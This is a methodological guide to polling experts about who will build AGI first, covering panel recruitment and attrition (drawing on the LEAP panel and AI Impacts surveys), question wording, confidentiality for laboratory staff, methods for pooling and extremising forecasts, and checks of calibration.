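Anyone with an account can answer a question on a public platform. For a closed panel, the organiser has to decide who counts as an expert, persuade those people to take part and bring them back for later rounds.

The most detailed public example is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. About once a month, panellists answer five or six questions about AI and explain their reasoning. In the first three rounds, 339 experts completed at least one survey. The institute also recruited 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, so it can later compare how accurate the groups were.

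### Whom to ask

The choice of people can change a poll's result greatly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey in which audience members at a Harvard event were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Before the event, the median answer was around 50%. When AI Impacts put a very similar question to AI researchers in 2023, the median of 1,321 answers was 5%. People who go to a public event about AI risk are probably more worried than most, but the Harvard survey also took place more than two years later, used slightly different wording and offered ranges instead of asking for a number.

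It helps to list who qualifies before inviting anyone. Survey researchers call this list a sampling frame. LEAP's frame consists of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. The institute found them through sources such as citation counts, the best-reviewed papers at two leading conferences, lists of contributors to recent AI models and think tank staff pages.

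Several developers name few of the people behind their models, so the institute found fewer staff than it wanted from some laboratories. This matters for forecasting who will be first, because the panel will have fewer members from secretive companies, and outsiders may underestimate those companies. An organiser who asks "who" instead of "when" could also replace some of the economists with people who know about chips, data centres and company finances.

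Referrals can fill gaps, but people tend to recommend those who think like them. LEAP's invitees could suggest two experts they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which led to 172 more invitations. The institute accepted only people who fitted one of its existing categories or had enough academic citations.

Most people on such a list never take part, and some groups are harder to recruit than others:

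| Group | People on LEAP's full list | Completed at least one survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

The people who accept may also have different opinions from those who don't. About 18% of LEAP's target population worked at a leading AI laboratory, but only 8% of the respondents did. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it includes many people who worry about AI risk. People with ties to it made up 14% of the target population and 28% of respondents. The institute corrected for both differences by counting some answers more heavily than others, which hardly changed the overall results.

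Weighting can correct only for traits that the organiser has recorded. If the laboratory employees who agree to take part are mostly those with no access to secret projects, counting them twice doesn't supply the views of colleagues who have access. Weighting also gives a few people a lot of influence in a small panel. Suppose 4 of 50 panellists work at laboratories and the organiser raises their share of the total weight from 8% to 18%. If one of them raises her probability for Lab A from 30% to 70%, the panel's average rises by 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 without weighting.

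AI Impacts uses a much broader sample of a single profession. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups responded at similar rates, which makes it less likely that one type of researcher dominated the results. But most published researchers don't work on the largest models, and if they don't know which company is ahead, surveying 2,778 of them isn't much better than surveying 50.

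### Persuading people to take part and stay

LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a full year of about 12 surveys, or roughly $167 per survey. Superforecasters get half as much. LEAP also awards prizes for accurate forecasts and for the best written reasons. The institute keeps its criteria for judging the reasons secret so that nobody can write to please the judges.

The number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but only by 4% between the second and third. A panel that lost people at the same rate would need about 68 experts at the start to have 50 in the third round. About 7% of the people on LEAP's full list took part, and at that rate recruiting 68 would take nearly 1,000 invitations. Personal invitations to a shorter project might get a higher response rate.

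How the organiser pays also affects who stays. LEAP pays for each completed survey, so someone who misses a month still has a financial reason to answer the next one. The Social Science Prediction Platform instead pays members $200 for their first six months if they complete forecasts for 80% of the projects, according to its *About the Forecasting Panel*. This encourages regular answers, but a member who has missed too many projects to reach 80% has no financial reason to continue.

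Paid panellists may rush, so the institute removed people who both averaged less than 15 minutes per survey and wrote fewer than ten words per explanation. It didn't use speed alone because several panellists finish early by skipping questions on which they have inside information. The rule excluded only 2 experts and 35 members of the public. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

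### Small changes in wording

The 2023 AI Impacts survey also suggests that wording affects forecasts. Its median dates were 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so it's hard to see why the second date should be 69 years later. The dates for a 10% chance were 2027 and 2037, only ten years apart. Perhaps the word "occupations" made respondents think of particular jobs that would be hard to automate, but the dates alone can't show this.

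A headline based on only one of these wordings hides the disagreement. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2059 and acknowledged that leaving out the answers about full automation biased this figure. The warning is useful, but most people who quote such a date leave it out. If an organiser gives each random half of a panel a different wording, both results belong in the headline.

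Forecasters may interpret even a carefully worded question differently. The institute dropped a LEAP question about how many classroom hours pupils would spend with AI tools because forecasters had interpreted it in opposing ways. A written explanation for each forecast reveals such problems. If one panellist justifies her forecast for Google by citing its research staff and another cites its investment in Anthropic, they probably disagree about what counts as Google.

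The briefing can also introduce errors. LEAP gives panellists background information and past data with each question. When they forecast what share of American work hours AI would assist, they saw a current figure of 2%, but a later version of the underlying study implied about 4.1%. The median expert forecast for 2030 was 18%, and nobody knows whether the newer figure would have raised it. The choice of data matters even more in a briefing on who will build AGI. A chart of model rankings puts different companies ahead than a chart of computing power does, so the organiser should show both or neither.

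In LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year in which they expected this to happen, if it does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI for this question as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

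The median expert gave an 80% probability of panel agreement before 2100 and a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. The expert date applies only if the panel agrees before 2100, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40% (80% times 50%). This figure is rough because the two medians may come from different people, but it means AGI does not become as likely as not until after 2050.

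A footnote in the same article defines AGI as a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile. Panellists presumably used the longer definition, so a journalist who copied the footnote would misreport which event they forecast. Every summary of a question about who builds AGI should repeat the full definition or link to it.

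### When a forecast of votes looks like a probability

In LEAP's first wave, panellists read descriptions of scenarios with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They estimated what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. In the first version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues reported these figures as the experts' probabilities for the scenarios.

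A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, criticised a question that made panellists choose among three scenarios. Even the slow scenario included substantial progress, such as AI being able to handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Panellists who expected AI to stagnate had no matching answer, and the critic argued that the slow scenario might lead everyone to treat it as the minimum. The critic also objected that the published summary left out the words "best match", which matter because someone can think the slow scenario is the closest of the three without expecting it to come true.

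One of the LEAP researchers, replying in a personal capacity, said that "best matching" also covered outcomes slower than the slow scenario, that panellists could understand this, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. He added that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers less careful, and that other LEAP questions covered a wider range of outcomes. He agreed that the summary should have included "best matching" and promised to correct it.

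The critic later raised a more basic objection, that a forecast share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. Her forecast, the average share she expects, is then 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 10, or 24%. If she expected 30% to choose "rapid" even when progress was slower, her forecast would be 40%, though her probability would still be 20%. Nobody can work out her probability from her forecast without knowing how she expects the other panellists to vote.

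The researcher had defended the presentation as an appeal to the wisdom of the future panel, which also makes it possible to reward accurate answers. But by early December 2025 the institute had changed the text, which now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The critic was right on this point. The possible effect of the three scenarios is harder to judge, because measuring it would require a second version of the question with different scenarios. The AGI question in wave 8 avoids the confusion over shares because experts give the *probability* that more than half of the panel will agree.

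In the same exchange, the critic cited an earlier survey by the institute in which the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The researcher regarded this as a problem with measuring very low probabilities rather than with wording in general. It could still affect an AGI poll, where a university or a small start-up may have far less than a 1% chance of being first. The form should accept decimals, and the organiser should not read much into the difference between 0.2% and 1%.

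A summary caused another dispute. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the institute's blog post about wave 5 left out important nuance from the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, and the forecasts were about when AI would beat superforecasters, so it had an interest in the matter. An organiser can limit such disputes by publishing the exact question and the full spread of answers next to any headline.

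### Hiding the panel's figure, then showing it

If panellists can see the combined forecast before they answer, later answers partly repeat earlier ones. Suppose 50 panellists have independent opinions about Lab A, each with a typical error of 20 points. The average of all 50 has a typical error of about 2.8 points. Now suppose the first five answer alone, and each of the other 45 sees their average and moves halfway towards it. The first five then account for 55% of the final average instead of 10%, and its typical error rises to about 5.1 points.

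The damage is hard to see afterwards, because the spread of the later 45 answers falls by half and the panel appears to agree more. But seeing the panel's figure may also help someone notice that they have misread the question or overlooked a company. An organiser can get independent answers and still catch such mistakes by hiding the figure until everyone has answered, then showing it with the panellists' reasons and letting them revise. The organiser should keep and publish both sets of answers. If the answers move closer together but nobody gives a new reason, people are probably copying the group.

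The default hiding period on Metaculus is too short for this, so the organiser should ask for a longer one or collect the first answers with a survey form. LEAP lets panellists edit their forecasts for a short time after each survey opens and uses only their final answers in its analysis. Using only final answers is simpler, but it loses the record of who changed their mind.

Discussion doesn't necessarily lead to agreement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then worked in mixed teams and read another team's arguments. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2023) reports that after months of this, the median AI expert still gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human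 extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

Both groups were arguing about a question that no evidence could settle for decades. Panellists discussing who will build AGI first have more facts to work with, such as the size of a new data centre or the departure of a research team. Discussion may correct mistakes about those facts, but panellists can still disagree about whether computing power matters more than researchers. The organiser should therefore ask them to write down what they disagree about, and not treat a lack of agreement as a failure.

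Senior people can also dominate a discussion. If the organiser shares panellists' reasons without names, a junior researcher can challenge a laboratory's chief scientist without knowing it. Panellists will still recognise who wrote some arguments, so they should be able to ask the organiser to shorten or withhold their own.

### Employees of the laboratories

LEAP's first three waves had no question about which organisation will build AGI, and its AGI question in wave 8 covered only whether and when AGI will be built. Wave 4, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, came closer with questions about technology companies' valuations and hiring, but a company can become more valuable without being the first to build AGI. The AI Impacts surveys cover when advanced AI will arrive, how fast it will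 develop and what it will do. Sandberg and Bostrom did ask experts in 2011 who would be first, but only by type of organisation. If an organiser asks experts to name a company, some of the best-informed panellists will be employees of the candidates, a problem that these surveys largely avoid.

Employees may favour their own laboratory because they like it, own shares in it or see its successes every day. They may also be right, since they know about results that outsiders haven't seen. And people who think a laboratory will win are more likely to take a job there. Any of these three causes could explain why employees give their own laboratory a high forecast.

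The evidence on whether experts' forecasts vary with where they work is mixed. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between LEAP's groups of experts, few of them statistically significant. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading laboratories and universities and found that the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth in AI abilities. Neither study tested whether people favour their own employer. Such a bias could disappear in an industry average, because if staff at Lab A favour Lab A and staff at Lab B favour Lab B, the two biases partly cancel out.

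An organiser can check whether employees favour their own laboratory by comparing the forecasts each laboratory's staff give for their employer. Suppose staff at Lab A give it 50%, staff at Lab B give theirs 45% and staff at Lab C give theirs 40%, for a total of 135%. A single round like this doesn't prove bias, because all three groups could have good private news at the same time. If the total stays well above 100% round after round, the three groups can't all be well calibrated. The organiser should then publish the combined forecast with and without employees' answers about their own laboratory.

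To do this, the organiser has to record affiliations, including former employers, consulting work and shares. LEAP asks people for their main affiliation when they enrol, because someone the institute found through academic papers may now work at an AI company. The organiser should have no stake in the race either. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

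Employees also need protection, because someone who thinks a rival is ahead may not want her manager to know. Confidentiality is better than full anonymity, which would prevent the organiser from paying panellists, scoring them or following them from one round to the next. Under confidentiality, the organiser stores names separately from answers and publishes results under codes or by group.

Group results can still reveal individual answers. Suppose the average for Lab A is 30% across all 50 panellists and 28.5% without the two who work there. Anyone can work out that the two employees gave it 66% on average, and each employee can then calculate the other's answer. To prevent this, the organiser can combine staff from all laboratories into one figure and publish it only if it covers at least five people.

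An employee who has just seen a breakthrough may be unable to answer honestly without breaking her contract. Panellists should therefore be able to skip any question without giving a reason, as some do in LEAP, although the forecast then loses the best-informed people when their knowledge matters most. The organiser should not publish who skipped which questions, because if four employees of one laboratory suddenly stop answering, that may itself suggest a breakthrough.

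### Repeating the questions

A repeated poll is most informative when the same people answer the same question each time. Suppose individual forecasts for Lab A have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 50 new people in each round, the average has to change by about 8 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the same 50 people return and their individual changes have a standard deviation of 8 points, a change of just over 2 points is enough.

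LEAP repeated one of its first questions after nine months. Panellists had rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The change can't be due to new members, but it may not represent people who left the panel.

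AI Impacts repeats its survey with a new sample each time. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions were nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier. The number of respondents also grew from 738 to 2,778, so a different mix of people may explain part of the change. AI Impacts has since published the results of its 2024 survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Those researchers answered before the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, so their answers are a poor guide to opinion in late 2026.

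The organiser should keep the main question's wording fixed, even if a better one comes to mind. If the wording has to change, half the panel can answer the old version and half the new one for a round. Vague words need fixed meanings too. Since September 2022, the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel*, which regularly polls over 80 economists, has used only "substantial" and "measurable" to describe the size of an effect, and it defines both.

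New questions can be added alongside the fixed one. LEAP takes ideas for questions from research papers, forecasting platforms, public statements by AI leaders, its advisers and its own panellists. It has also used open answers from one wave as the options in the next. For example, panellists first described the main weaknesses of current AI systems in their own words, then in the next wave forecast how many experts would still consider each weakness serious in 2030. An AGI panel could produce its list of organisations in the same way.

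### A questionnaire and timetable for about 50 people

The questionnaire below uses the model question's definition and its deadline at the end of 2035. It separates when AGI arrives from who builds it first, because a company that leads today has a better chance if AGI arrives soon. LEAP's ninth wave used a similar approach for AI risks. Forecasters considered specific scenarios for AI progress for many of its questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

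*Please read the definition and rules first. You may skip any question without giving a reason.*

1. *When will an organisation first announce a system that passes the test? Divide 100% among "by the end of 2029", "from 2030 to 2035" and "not by the end of 2035".*
2. *Suppose the announcement comes by the end of 2029. Divide 100% among the listed organisations and "Other".*
3. *Suppose it comes from 2030 to 2035. Divide 100% among the same answers.*
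4. *Which organisation's model will be first on the named public ranking six months from today? Divide 100% among the same answers.*
5. *What is the main reason for your highest figure in question 2? What could happen in the next six months that would change it most?*
6. *Which AI developers have employed or paid you in the past three years, and in which do you own shares? Only the organiser will see this answer.*

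The first three answers combine into an overall forecast. If a panellist gives the three periods 30%, 40% and 30%, and gives Lab A 35% in question 2 and 25% in question 3, Lab A's overall chance is 0.3 × 35% + 0.4 × 25%, or 20.5%. The organiser should show her this figure and let her change her answers if it surprises her. The organiser can score answers to question 4 while the main question is still open.

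| When | What the organiser does | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–3 | Lists the people who qualify and tests the questions on outsiders | Few names from secretive developers |
| Weeks 4–7 | Invites people, records their affiliations and asks them to name candidate organisations | Those who accept differ from those invited |
| Week 8 | Sends the definition and a practice question | Panellists read the test in different ways |
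| Weeks 9–10 | Collects first answers with the combined figure hidden | Very quick answers with no reasons |
| Week 11 | Shows the median, the spread and unsigned reasons, then allows revisions | Answers converge without new arguments |
| Weeks 12–13 | Publishes both sets of answers with the full wording | A headline that leaves out a condition |
| Months 6, 9 and 12 | Repeats questions 1–3 unchanged and sets a new date for question 4 | One laboratory's staff leave or stop answering |

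Four rounds would cost about $36,000 in participation fees, before any prizes, if the panel started with 68 people and had LEAP's rates of pay and drop-out. A smaller budget could pay for two rounds, six months apart. That would be better than four rounds with unpaid volunteers if most of the volunteers want a particular contender to win.

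## Combining many forecasts into one

A panel of 50 people produces 50 sets of probabilities, but most readers want a single set. Combining the forecasts is called pooling. The pooling formula can change which company gets the highest probability of building AGI first, so the organiser should choose it before anyone answers.

### The mean, the geometric mean and the median

Suppose three experts have answered, and each favours a different company. The last three rows of the table show three ways to pool their forecasts.

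| | Alphabet | OpenAI | Anthropic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Expert 2 | 20% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Expert 3 | 20% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Arithmetic mean | 30.0% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 10.0% |
| Geometric mean, renormalised | 31.0% | 24.6% | 33.0% | 11.4% |
| Median, renormalised | 28.6% | 28.6% | 28.6% | 14.3% |

For the arithmetic mean, the organiser adds the three probabilities for each answer and divides by three. For the geometric mean, she multiplies them and takes the cube root (with *n* experts, the *n*th root). For OpenAI, 20 × 50 × 10 is 10,000, and the cube root is 21.5. The geometric means for the four answers add up to only 87.5, so she renormalises them by dividing each by that total, which gives OpenAI 24.6%.

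The median, or middle figure, is 20% for each company and 10% for "Other". These add up to 70%, and renormalising them to 100% leaves the three companies tied. Some platforms don't renormalise. In a question group, which puts several separate questions on one page, Metaculus pools the forecasts for each answer separately and doesn't make the results add up to 100%.

The arithmetic mean suits an organiser who thinks one of the experts is right about the race but can't tell which. If the three experts are equally likely to be right, Anthropic's probability is the average of their forecasts of 20%, 20% and 60%, or about 33%.

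The geometric mean gives low figures much more influence than the arithmetic mean does. Suppose Expert 3 lowers OpenAI from 10% to 1% and gives the difference to Anthropic. OpenAI's arithmetic mean falls from 26.7% to 23.7%, but its geometric mean falls from 24.6% to 12.9%. If he says 0%, the geometric mean is zero whatever the other experts say. That makes sense if he knows that OpenAI has abandoned the project, but not if he was careless. An organiser who uses this method should set a minimum forecast, such as 0.1%.

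In return, the geometric mean gives the same result whether the experts update on new information before their forecasts are pooled or the organiser updates the pooled forecast. Suppose some news is twice as likely to appear if Anthropic is going to win as if anyone else is. Anthropic's pooled probability rises to 49.6% in either order. With the arithmetic mean, it is 50.0% if the organiser updates the pooled forecast and 47.2% if the experts update first.

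The median is unaffected by how extreme the outlying answers are. When Expert 3 cut their forecast for OpenAI to 1%, OpenAI's median stayed the same. This protects a public website against typing errors and joke answers, but it also discards a well-informed person's strong opinion.

Merging two answers can also change the result. If the list had combined Alphabet and OpenAI, the experts would have given the pair 70%, 70% and 30%. The arithmetic mean for the pair is 56.7% with either list. The geometric mean is 55.6% when the companies are listed separately and 57.6% when they are combined, and the median rises from 57.1% to 70%. With these two methods, the pooled forecast depends on the list even if the experts have no partition dependence. For a panel of invited experts and a list of companies, the arithmetic mean is the safest default.

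### Giving some forecasts more weight

A forecast from last year may not reflect a new model or a merger, so platforms often give recent forecasts more weight. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) studied forecasts about international politics in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* and multiplied each forecast's weight by 0.6 for every day that passed. A new forecast replaced the same person's old one. The questions were open for 56 days on average. On an AGI question that runs for years, the same rule would leave a month-old forecast with less than a millionth of its original weight.

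A half-life of six months would be more reasonable. If Expert 1 answered a year ago, Expert 2 six months ago and Expert 3 today, their weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The weighted mean is then 24.3% for Alphabet, 22.9% for OpenAI, 42.9% for Anthropic and 10% for "Other". Anthropic gains almost ten points because the expert who favored it answered last. A panel that answers within the same two weeks doesn't need recency weights.

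Weighting forecasters by past accuracy is harder because it requires a track record. Metaculus used to publish a second pooled forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, which adjusted and weighted each user's forecasts with a statistical model. On questions that resolved in 2021, it had a Brier score of 0.107, against 0.108 for the ordinary community forecast, an improvement of about 1%. A comment on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives scores of 0.122 and 0.127 for all questions, an improvement of about 4%. Metaculus retired the method in November 2024.

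Asking people how much they know is easier, but the evidence for it is mixed. Baron and colleagues got better scores when they weighted forecasters by their self-rated expertise on each question. Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012) found only a marginal benefit in *The Good Judgment Project*, which also studied forecasts about international politics. They thought people were poor at judging how their own knowledge compares with the group's.

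A panel that forecasts one model ranking per round has only four results after four rounds, far too few to tell skill from luck. Equal weights are better until the members have answered dozens of questions. If an organiser gave Expert 3 half the total weight, the panel's forecast for Anthropic would rise from 33.3% to 40%, so readers would need to see the track record that justified the extra weight.

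### Making the pooled forecast more extreme

Averages of probabilities tend to be too cautious. On a yes/no question, an organiser can correct for this by extremising, which means moving the pooled probability away from 50%. Baron and colleagues used this formula:

*t*(*p*) = *p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*)

Here *p* is the pooled probability and *a* sets how far the formula moves it. Setting *a* to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 2.5 turns a forecast of 70% into 89%. If *a* is below 1, the forecast moves towards 50%, which helps when people have been overconfident.

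Moving the average forecast closer to 0% or 100% might make it more accurate. One reason is that if the best available estimate is 90%, a forecaster can be too high by at most 10 points but too low by as much as 90, so random errors pull the mean down, though not the median.

The other reason, which affects both, is that forecasters know they are missing information, so they keep their answers closer to 50%. If everyone says 60% but each has different evidence, someone who could see all of it would have good reason to be more confident than any of them.

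*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0% to 100%. Two experts each see one flip land heads, so each puts the chance of heads on the next flip at two-thirds. If they saw the same flip, the pooled forecast should also be two-thirds. If they saw different flips, they have seen two heads between them, and the pooled forecast should be three-quarters. The formula above gives three-quarters when *a* is about 1.58. The experts report the same numbers in both cases, so the organiser can't choose *a* without knowing how much their evidence overlaps.

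*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) presents a mathematical model of forecasters whose information partly overlaps. In this model, when forecasters differ in how much they know, moving the pooled forecast slightly towards 0% or 100% is more likely to improve it than to worsen it. The result doesn't extend to large shifts, and the best amount depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

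The formula can be extended to several answers by raising each pooled probability to the power *a* and renormalising. This moves the forecast away from equal shares, which are 25% each in the example. But *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that the push should, more precisely, be directly away from a prior probability. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) describes this as the base rate that the experts and the decision-maker all know. If *b*ᵢ is the base rate for answer *i*, the extremised probability is proportional to:

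*b*ᵢ × (*p*ᵢ / *b*ᵢ)^*a*

The base rate makes a big difference in the example. The second row below uses equal shares as the base rate, and the third uses invented rates of 30% for each company and 10% for "Other".

| | Alphabet | OpenAI | Anthropic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 30.0% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 10.0% |
| *a* = 2, away from equal shares | 31.9% | 25.2% | 39.4% | 3.5% |
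| *a* = 2, away from 30/30/30/10 | 29.8% | 23.5% | 36.8% | 9.9% |

All three experts gave "Other" 10%, but the first version lowers it to 3.5%. That would be right if they had all started at 25% and each had found separate evidence against an unlisted winner. If they had all started at 10% and learned nothing about unlisted developers, the combined forecast should stay at about 10%. Nobody has built AGI before, so an organiser would have to make up the base rate.

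### When everyone reads the same news

Most people forecasting who will build the first AGI see the same model releases, rankings and reports about data centres. On a public platform, they can usually see the crowd's forecast too. Their evidence may therefore overlap too much to justify extremising.

Forecasters can disagree even when they have the same evidence. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk. Expert 1 may favour Alphabet because he thinks computing power decides the race, while Expert 3 favours Anthropic because she thinks researchers do. If both know the same facts, they differ only in how they interpret them, and pooling their forecasts adds no new facts.

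Shared news can also make everyone wrong in the same direction. If 50 forecasters each have a typical error of 20 points, the typical error of their average is 2.8 points when their errors are uncorrelated, but 14.3 when the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, adding more forecasters cannot bring it below 14.1. Extremising makes a shared error worse if it moves the forecast further towards the wrong company.

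Ungar and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that nobody can remove from uncertainty that comes from one person's ignorance. They thought, for example, that experts could predict exchange rates little better than newspaper readers could, but that somebody usually knows the result of a rigged election in advance. The AGI race involves both kinds, because nobody knows which method will work in five years, but staff at each laboratory know about results that outsiders haven't seen.

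Extremising is therefore easier to justify for a panel with staff from several competing laboratories than for a panel of outsiders. But staff may favour their own employer, and extremising doesn't remove that bias.

The organiser can use the panellists' written reasons to judge how much their evidence overlaps. If 40 of 50 panellists cite the same ranking, the organiser should leave *a* at 1. The case for making the pooled forecast more extreme is also weaker after panellists have read each other's reasons, because they then share more information. But sharing may not remove the benefit entirely. In the study by Ungar and colleagues, forecasters in teams of 15 to 20 explained their predictions to one another, and the most accurate method still made the teams' pooled forecasts more extreme, perhaps because different teams had found different information.

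### How the methods compare

Baron and colleagues give the clearest figures on extremising. In the first year of their study, 1,973 people forecast international events such as elections. For 80 questions with two possible outcomes, the researchers looked for the *a* that gave the best average Brier score, separately for the forecasters who rated themselves more expert on each question and for the rest.

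| Forecasters and method | Best *a* | Brier score without extremising | With extremising |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The median beat the mean in both groups before extremising, but the mean did better after it, with its score improving by 21% for the more expert group and 29% for the other. The less expert group needed more extremising, which fits the idea that people who know they are missing information stay closer to 50%. But the researchers chose *a* using the same 80 questions they used to measure the improvement, so the gain on new questions would probably be somewhat smaller.

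Ungar and colleagues also found that extremising helped more than giving recent forecasts extra weight or weighting people by their test results. They used an *a* of 3 to 4. The plain median came a close second and doesn't require choosing *a*. They caution that the same *a* may not suit every problem, and that one could argue against extremising when all forecasters give the same answer.

Other researchers average log odds, where the log odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On a yes/no question this gives the same result as the renormalised geometric mean. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) multiply the average log odds by a single factor. Their method beat several widely used ones on forecasts by more than 1,300 experts about 69 geopolitical events. According to the summary in *Aggregating forecasts*,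 these included the mean and the median, and the best factor was between 1.161 and 3.921. Factors in that range move the combined forecast closer to 0 or 1, by anywhere from very little to a great deal.

In *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, Turner and colleagues (2014) corrected each person's forecast and then averaged the log odds, and they report a 26.7% better Brier score than simple averaging. This seems to conflict with Ungar and colleagues, who got worse results when they extremised before averaging. The scale used for averaging probably explains much of the difference. Doubling everyone's log odds and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first and then doubling. With probabilities, the order matters because extremising first pushes the few forecasts on the wrong side of 50% further the wrong way.

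The gaps between methods are smaller without extremising. An informal test compared three methods on 856 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus, each giving extra weight to recent forecasts. Averaging log odds had a Brier score of 0.116, the median 0.121 and the mean 0.122. On 330 more recent questions, the scores were 0.090, 0.091 and 0.094.

These figures don't show which method is best for multiple-choice questions. Baron and colleagues thought their formula should be easy to extend to more than two answers, but didn't try it. An organiser of an AGI poll can use the formulas but shouldn't assume the same gains, and certainly shouldn't copy an *a* of 2.5 from questions about elections.

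### What to publish beside the pooled figure

In the worked example, each expert favours a different company, but a headline could still say that experts expect Anthropic to win, with a 33.3% chance. If Expert 3 moved ten points from Anthropic to OpenAI, all three companies would have a mean of 30%. Readers need the spread of answers to see how much the experts disagree. The organiser can print every answer when there are only three experts. For a panel of 50, she can give, for each company, the range containing the middle half of the answers and the share of panellists who think it is the most likely winner.

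Results for subgroups show whether the pooled figure depends on who took part. Suppose 40 outsiders give Lab A 25% on average and 10 laboratory employees give it 45%. The pooled mean is 29%, but it would be 35% with equal numbers from each group. The 29% alone doesn't show that the groups disagree. The organiser should choose the subgroups in advance and keep each large enough to protect its members' anonymity.

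The number of forecasters and the date of each forecast help readers interpret changes in the combined forecast. In an example from Metaculus, Alex, Bailey and Cedar give an event probabilities of 80%, 60% and 20%. The community forecast is 60%, but it falls to 50% when Bailey withdraws, even though Alex and Cedar haven't changed their forecasts. On a chart of the community forecast alone, it would look as if new evidence that day had made the event less likely.

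A table of individual forecasts with codes instead of names would let readers recalculate the result with another formula. If even that would reveal who said what, the organiser can publish the pooled figures from all three methods. The caption under the headline figure can be short:

*Anthropic 33%, Alphabet 30%, OpenAI 27%, Other 10%. Unweighted mean of three experts who answered between 5 and 9 October 2026. Individual forecasts for Anthropic ranged from 20% to 60%, and each expert had a different favourite.*

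## Checking whether such forecasts are calibrated

The question of who builds AGI first will resolve only once, so the evidence on calibration has to come from other questions. The most useful are those that also asked people to pick a winner among AI developers.

### How many resolved questions it takes

To measure calibration, an organiser sorts old forecasts into groups, such as those between 25% and 35%, and compares each group's average forecast with the share of its events that happened. If events given about 30% happened 45% of the time, the forecasts in that range were too low.

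In a small group, luck alone can produce such a gap. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to each of 20 independent events, and 30% is the right figure for all of them. The chance that exactly *k* of them happen is:

C(20, *k*) × 0.3^*k* × 0.7^(20 − *k*)

Here C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* events out of 20. On average 6 events happen, but the number is from 2 to 10 in 97.5% of cases. So an organiser who counts 2 or 10 events has little reason to call the forecaster badly calibrated.

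The same test misses real errors. If the events actually had a 45% chance, the count would still fall between 2 and 10 about three times in four. To have an 80% chance of detecting an error at the usual 5% significance level, the organiser needs about 44 events if the true chance is 50%, 170 if it is 40%, and nearly 700 if it is 35%.

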